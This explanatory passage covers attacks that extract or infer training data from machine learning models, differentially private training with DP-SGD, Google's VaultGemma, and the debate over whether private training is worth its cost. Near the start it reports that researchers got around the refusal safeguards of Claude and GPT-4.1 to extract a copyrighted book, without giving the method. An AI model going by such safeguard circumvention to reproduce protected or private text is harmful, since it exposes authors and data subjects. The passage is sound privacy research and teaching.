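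Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing their training data, but these don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Counting only long passages that matched the text almost word for word, they extracted 95.8% of a Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1.

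The settings differed between models, so these figures aren't a ranking. The book is also an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts produced no more than 10% of the text. The results may not apply to the newer models that have since replaced these four.

More recent evidence comes from computer code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* reports that in 2026 OpenAI retracted SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, after finding that leading models could reproduce its official solutions almost word for word.

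Famous novels are already public, so these results matter more for copyright than for privacy. They still show that a model can store long passages exactly. A private document that appears once in the training data is much less likely to be extracted than a novel that appears many times.

### Membership inference on models

Most membership inference attacks measure how well the model fits a record and compare the result with a threshold. Stronger versions train other models with and without the record, then check which group the target model resembles. *ImpMIA* uses Haim and colleagues' equations to infer membership. The attacker searches a pool of candidate images for those that best satisfy the equations, instead of generating new ones.

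The success of these attacks varies widely. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* cites a 2024 study in which membership inference barely beat random guessing on the data used for a language model's main training. Models are far more vulnerable to attacks on the smaller datasets used to adapt them afterwards.

The same paper argues that even a successful attack may prove little. If Alice finds that the training data include a record matching her neighbour Neil, the record may belong to someone else with the same age, job and postcode. She can be sure it is Neil's only if the data cover the entire population, in which case his membership was never secret. This argument is good for records with a few common attributes but much weaker for a photograph or a genome, which would rarely match anyone else.

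Membership inference reveals less than reconstruction, but a system that prevents a strong enough form of membership inference also prevents accurate reconstruction. Balle and colleagues explain this by considering an attacker who knows that the missing record is one of two candidates. An attacker who could reconstruct the record accurately could pick the candidate closer to the reconstruction, and so learn which one the developer used.

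### Which attacks descend from the 2003 paper

The regression attack descends directly from database reconstruction attacks, since it turns coefficients into noisy sums and solves them with the methods developed for databases. Balle and colleagues consider an attacker who knows all but one record. They cite differential privacy as their inspiration, which itself grew out of the work on database reconstruction.

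The other attacks arose separately. Gradient inversion came from research on federated learning, and text extraction from research on what language models memorise. Haim and colleagues built on theories of why neural networks perform well on new data, and did not cite Dinur and Nissim. Membership inference has roots in the 2008 attack on genetic averages, but the methods for machine learning mostly follow work by Reza Shokri and colleagues in 2017.

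### When an output counts as a reconstruction

In the 2003 model, a successful attack is easy to recognise, because coin-flip bits can't be guessed with much better than 50% accuracy. Success is harder to judge with images and text, because an attacker may produce a plausible face that was never in the training data, or a famous sentence that anyone could have supplied. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* points out that an attacker without the training data has no objective way to check a reconstruction.

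Even researchers who have the training data can wrongly conclude that a model has memorised a text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows ChatGPT exactly repeating, on request, a Star Trek quotation that was probably in its training data and a piece of original prose that wasn't. Repetition on request proves nothing about a model's training, and the paper finds that less obvious versions of this mistake occur in realistic tests. It recommends running the same test on comparable text from outside the training data. If the model reproduces that text just as often, the result isn't evidence of memorisation.

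In 2024, Cohen, Nissim and colleagues looked for a general definition of reconstruction. Suppose every large collection of images contains the Mona Lisa. An attacker who outputs the Mona Lisa has matched a training image, but could have done so without seeing the model. Balle and colleagues had already proposed dealing with this by comparing the attacker with the best fixed guess.

That comparison fails if half the training images are copies of the Mona Lisa and the rest are private photographs of ordinary people. The best fixed guess is then almost always right, so even an attacker who recovers a private photograph cannot do noticeably better.

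Cohen and colleagues instead compare the attacker's output with itself. Let S be the real dataset, T a fresh dataset from the same source and z the attacker's output after seeing a model trained on S. The training method is protected if, for every attacker,

Pr[z reconstructs part of S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[z reconstructs part of T] + δ.

The Mona Lisa is in both S and T, so outputting it doesn't break the rule. A stranger's private photograph is in S but almost certainly not in T, so an attacker who regularly recovers such photographs does break it. The researchers call this rule *Narcissus resiliency* because the attacker competes with its own reflection. Differential privacy and protection against membership inference are both special cases of the definition, given suitable choices of what counts as a reconstruction and where the data come from.

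Unlike differential privacy, the general definition has no dependable composition rule. Two releases can each reveal nothing about a secret but reveal it when combined, as the published count and the hint do in Dwork and Naor's proof.

The definition also requires a source of fresh datasets, but someone testing a finished chatbot has only one model and one training set. For this case, Cohen and colleagues proposed a separate test based on program length. An extraction is convincing if a short program can produce the text using the model, but no program nearly as short can produce it without the model. If the attack takes 1,000 characters of code and the shortest program that prints the text without the model takes 100,000, the extraction scores 0.99 out of a possible 1.

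The length of the attack alone isn't enough to show memorization. A short program can print "34" a thousand times without any model, so getting that text from a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot memorized it. No short program can print a long passage of ordinary prose in the same way. The Bible also passes this test, but few people would consider it a worrying leak, so the researchers suggest counting only texts that appear just a few times in the training data.

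No general method can find the length of the shortest program for a given text. Researchers can estimate it by compressing the text with standard software, but the software may miss a hidden pattern. Cohen and colleagues showed that this problem is unavoidable under a standard cryptographic assumption. They constructed pairs of cases, one a real extraction and the other a fake, that no efficient test can tell apart.

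## What differentially private training guarantees

A developer can protect a model from all these attacks, including ones that nobody has invented yet, by training it with differential privacy. The standard method is *DP-SGD*, which *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) made practical for neural networks by building on earlier versions. DP-SGD adds noise throughout training. The simpler approach of adding noise once, to the finished parameters, generally fails because there is no useful limit on how much one record can change them, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model.

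### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training repeatedly computes a gradient from a small batch of records, then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. In DP-SGD, each step works as follows:

1. Include each record in the batch independently with probability q.
2. Compute each record's gradient separately. If its length is more than a cap C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up these clipped gradients, then add bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of σC to every entry.
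4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters.
5. Add the step's privacy loss to the running total.

In the federated learning example, the gradient of a 70-year-old woman with a blood pressure of 150 revealed her age and illness. If the hospital measures age and blood pressure in hundreds, her gradient is (−0.8, −0.56, −1.2), with a length of about 1.55. Capping the length at 1 shrinks her gradient to (−0.52, −0.36, −0.78). If the batch also contains two healthy patients with gradients of (0.1, 0.04, 0.12) and (0.3, 0.15, 0.39), theirs stay unchanged because they are already shorter than 1. The three gradients then add up to (−0.12, −0.17, −0.27).

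With σ = 1, the noise might be (0.6, −1.1, 0.3), which makes the sum (0.48, −1.27, 0.03). The hospital divides the sum by three, multiplies it by a step size of 0.1 and subtracts the result from the parameters, which change by −0.016, +0.042 and −0.001. Without noise, they would have changed by +0.004, +0.006 and +0.009, so this update is almost entirely noise.

Clipping alone wouldn't protect her, because dividing the second entry of her clipped gradient by the first still gives 0.7, her age in hundreds of years. But it limits how far she can move the sum to a distance of 1, just as Mr X can change a count by at most 1, so the hospital knows how much noise to add. The same noise is enough for a batch of any size. Its standard deviation in the average would fall from about 0.33 with three patients to about 0.0003 with 3,000, which is why private training works best with very large batches.

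### Adding up the steps

Each step releases a noisy sum over the training records, much like each round of Blum and colleagues' private k-means. If every record takes part in every step, T steps lose exactly as much privacy as T counting queries with noise of σ people. By the formula for the Gaussian mechanism, 10,000 steps with σ = 4 and δ = 1/100,000 would give an ε of about 432, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

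Abadi and colleagues calculated an ε of only 1.26 for the same number of steps and noise, with a random 1% of the records in each batch. Each record takes part in about 100 steps, and an attacker can't tell which. They also used a more precise method of adding up the privacy losses, the *moments accountant*, which tracks the distribution of the loss at each step instead of using a single limit. Advanced composition would have given an ε of 9.34.

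The guarantee holds even if the attacker sees every noisy gradient and knows every other training record. An attacker who sees only the finished model has less information. Trial runs on the same data also add to the total privacy loss if the developer uses them to choose settings for the final run.

### Why a large ε can still prevent reconstruction

At ε = 5, an attacker might be able to tell with 99.3% confidence which of two records a developer used. Recovering an unknown record is much harder, because the attacker starts with far more possibilities.

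Balle and colleagues proved a simple limit. Let κ be the chance of reconstructing the record accurately enough with the best guess made without seeing the model. After seeing an ε-differentially private model, the attacker's chance is at most

κ × e^ε.

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give the example of a training photograph of a car with a four-digit number plate. Suppose the attacker knows everything about the photograph except the number, and all 10,000 numbers are equally likely. If the developer had instead trained on a copy numbered 0000, the model would contain no information about the real number, and the attacker's guess would be right one time in 10,000. Replacing that copy with the real photograph can multiply the probability of any particular guess by at most e^ε. At ε = 5 this is about 148, so the attacker's chance of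 guessing the number is at most about 1.5%.

With m equally likely candidates, the same reasoning gives a slightly tighter limit of e^ε/(e^ε + m − 1). For two candidates, this equals the earlier limit for guessing a coin-flip bit. The table gives this limit for three kinds of secret, where ε limits the effect of replacing one record.

| ε | One of two known records | Four-digit number | Ten random letters |
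|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.03% | 1 in 52 trillion |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.5% | 1 in 950 billion |
| 8 | 99.97% | 23% | 1 in 47 billion |
| 10 | 99.995% | 69% | 1 in 6.4 billion |

An ε of 10 therefore gives almost no guarantee against membership inference, but still protects a random ten-letter password that appears in one record. This protection depends on what the attacker already knows, so if they have narrowed the password down to two possibilities, the first column applies. Balle and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any training method that prevents exact reconstruction well enough for every possible pair of candidates must be differentially private.

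Experiments support the distinction. When Hayes and colleagues gave the attacker all the noisy gradients but no list of candidates, reconstruction started to work well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for small photographs.

They also found that ε alone doesn't determine the risk. They trained models on digits with ε = 4 and gave the attacker ten candidates for the missing image. The simple formula gives no useful limit here, since 10% × e⁴ is more than 1. They instead calculated directly from the noise and batch size that the attacker could succeed at most about 20% of the time if each batch contained 1% of the data, and about 35% if it contained 99%. Their best attacks reached about 15% and 32%, so a better attack could improve on them only slightly.

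A developer who worries only about reconstruction can use such calculations to justify less noise. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) gives another numerical limit, based on Fano's inequality from information theory. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) describes a procedure for calculating a reconstruction bound for a particular use of DP-SGD. The developer can also choose a target bound and calculate the noise needed to meet it.

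Adding less noise can greatly improve accuracy. Hayes and colleagues took a network that other researchers had trained on public photographs and adapted its last layer to the small photographs. The adapted network classified 93.9% of new images correctly without differential privacy, 91.3% at ε = 100, 89.1% at ε = 10 and 61.9% at ε = 1.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, called it the largest open model yet trained from scratch with differential privacy. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, still used it as their example of a privately pretrained model.

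The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for Google's model. Google divided the 13 trillion tokens of training data into about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens each. Training took 100,000 steps with an average of 517,989 sequences per batch, so each sequence had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in any given batch and was used about four times on average.

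By this count, δ is slightly larger than one divided by the number of sequences, but the usual advice is to make it much smaller. The stated guarantee alone would therefore allow a system that published one random sequence in full. DP-SGD doesn't fail this way because it adds noise to every update.

The design follows from *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which models the trade-off between computing power, privacy and performance. For a given amount of computing power, a private model should be much smaller than an ordinary one and use much larger batches. Raising ε helps less and less unless the developer also adds data or computing power.

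The table compares VaultGemma's percentage scores with those of two models trained without privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now gives results comparable to ordinary training from about five years earlier. That is fair for two of these tests but generous for HellaSwag, where VaultGemma scores well below GPT-2, a model from 2019. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 has a newer design and Google trained it with a newer method.

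Google's researchers also ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million samples from VaultGemma's training data and found no matches, even allowing up to 10% of the text to differ. Every earlier Gemma model they compared with VaultGemma had memorised a detectable amount. The formal guarantee applies to any prompt, not just those in the test.

### The choice of unit

VaultGemma's ε of 2 limits the influence of one sequence, which may be a whole document, several short ones or part of a long one. A document of 10,000 tokens fills about ten sequences, so its guarantee weakens to ε = 20. Google also included some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. A short document that appeared seven times would have a weaker guarantee of ε = 14, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of 1.2 million.

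Sinha and McKenna say that if a fact appears in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". That slightly overstates the guarantee, because at ε = 2 an attacker who gave a claim a 1% chance of being true could raise that estimate to 6.9%. Sinha and McKenna also say that the model can generally provide a fact that appears in many sequences, which includes private facts. If a hundred web pages mention the same person's illness, the guarantee gives that person almost no protection.

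For data with a clear link to users, such as emails, Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting each user's data as a whole, so that all of one person's messages count as a single record. But this doesn't protect a secret that many people share. Suppose 30 employees mention the four-digit code for the office door in their emails, and a company trains a model with ε = 1 for each employee. The guarantee for the code is only ε = 30, which is no limit. The model could reveal the code even if no one employee's emails had much effect on it.

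The guarantee also covers only the data used in the private part of training. If a hospital uses differential privacy to adapt a public model to its patients' records, the model can still repeat text it memorised before that. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private can create "a false sense of security". The VaultGemma model's own guarantee does not cover its tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), which Google built without differential privacy.

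### Private fine-tuning and synthetic text

*Fine-tuning*, which means adapting an existing model, needs far less data and computing than training one from scratch. It works well when the model already has most of the knowledge it needs, as in the photograph experiment. In a Google talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) gave practical advice on the method.

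Private fine-tuning is much less successful at teaching a model new facts. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on AI products that didn't exist when GPT-J was trained. The model then wrote articles on these products, and an automatic checker found that 37.7% of its claims were correct when it was fine-tuned without privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 gave no measurable benefit. Private training also spread the model's predictions over more possible next words, which may make false statements more likely. VaultGemma was also less accurate than the ordinary Gemma models.

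A data holder can use a fine-tuned model to write *synthetic text* and release the text instead of the model. Training on that text uses no more of the privacy budget. In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) tested how much knowledge such text passes on. They created roughly 200,000 records on invented creatures, fine-tuned a model on them and had it generate synthetic records. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the synthetic records and asked it questions. About 200 records contained the answer to each question. They ran a similar test with recent news, using questions whose answers appeared in at least 200 articles.

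| What a four-billion-parameter model was trained on | Correct answers, creatures | Correct answers, news |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| The original records | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic records without privacy | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic records, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic records, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

This loss comes from current methods, not from the definition of differential privacy. With ε = 10 for each record, the limit for a fact in 200 records is ε = 2,000, so a private method could learn it perfectly. Liu and colleagues suggest that clipping may be partly responsible, because rare names and numbers tend to produce long gradients, which clipping shrinks the most. Fine-tuning a model privately on the original records gave only slightly better results than using synthetic ones, so most of the knowledge was lost before the model generated any text.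 The private runs also took about five times as much computing as ordinary training.

The private synthetic text kept much of the style and subject matter of the original. On a standard measure of similarity, the synthetic creature records scored 0.83 without privacy and 0.73 at ε = 10. This resemblance may be enough for tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, but modern models can already do these without the private data. Good results on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that private synthetic text can replace real records.

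Other methods avoid training directly on the private text. In *Private Evolution*, a model generates texts, and the method privately selects those most like the real ones. When Liu and colleagues tested this with a smaller model, the model learned nothing, because a model can't generate facts it wasn't trained on. *DP-RFT* (2026) uses the private text only to score a model's outputs and trains the model on those scores, so the model is never given an individual record.

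### Whether private training is worth its cost

In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Josep Domingo-Ferrer argues that differential privacy may often be unnecessary. He writes that meaningful privacy settings can lower a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more, while the attacks they prevent rarely work under realistic conditions. He is particularly concerned that European rules could force companies to accept lower accuracy for little benefit.

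He argues that an attacker could in principle reconstruct a table by running membership inference on every possible record, but that if a record contains 64 bits of unknown information, this is as hard as guessing a 64-bit encryption key. An attacker who tests only the likeliest records will mostly find ordinary ones, which are the least sensitive. Even a successful match may not reveal sensitive information. For example, it may not reveal a person's income if several people with the same age and job have different incomes.

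He also cites *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), a survey he wrote with two colleagues. It sets four conditions for a realistic attack. The target model must not be overfitted, its accuracy must be competitive, the attack's conclusions must be reliable, and the attack must need only a reasonable amount of computation. None of the attacks in the survey met all four. One met the first three on handwritten digits but required too much computation, because it needed 50 additional models. The two strongest attacks were reliable on most datasets but generally failed the other conditions.

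Evidence from language models partly supports him. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran one of the strongest known attacks on models with up to a billion parameters. The attack worked, but in practical settings, given a random training text and a random unused one, it would pick the training text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

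The main reply is that averages can hide serious harm to a few people. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, had already made this argument with an extreme example. Suppose a system reveals whether Mr X's record was in the training data and nothing about anyone else. In a test on 50,000 records, this would raise the attacker's overall detection rate by at most 1 in 50,000, so the system would look almost perfectly private even though Mr X would have no privacy.

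Aerni and colleagues then retested five defences without formal guarantees. They adapted the attack to each defence and added unusual images to the training data to represent the most vulnerable records. All five leaked about ten times as much as the standard tests had measured. A carefully tuned version of DP-SGD protected these records better than any of the five, with similar accuracy of at least 88%. The papers that introduced the five had compared them only with versions of DP-SGD that were at most 80% accurate, which made private training appear to reduce accuracy more than necessary.

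Domingo-Ferrer objects that tests with random, unusual records are too pessimistic. These tests do exaggerate the risk to a typical person. But people with unusual records often have the most to lose, as the census results for people unlike their neighbours showed, and the average risk is a poor measure of theirs.

His objection to the loss of performance is harder to answer. The tuned DP-SGD in Aerni and colleagues' comparison used so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless. The evidence that it works therefore comes from tests against known attacks, as did the evidence for the defences that failed. Developers who want a strong guarantee still have to accept losses like those of VaultGemma or the photograph classifier at ε = 1.

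The four conditions also leave out some serious risks. Training 50 extra models takes too much computation for a large language model but may be practical for a small hospital model. The conditions also don't apply to text extraction, which can produce long passages without any membership test. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that membership can be sensitive when everyone in the training data has the same disease. A hospital releasing such a model would need a small ε, because the attacker has only two possibilities to choose between.
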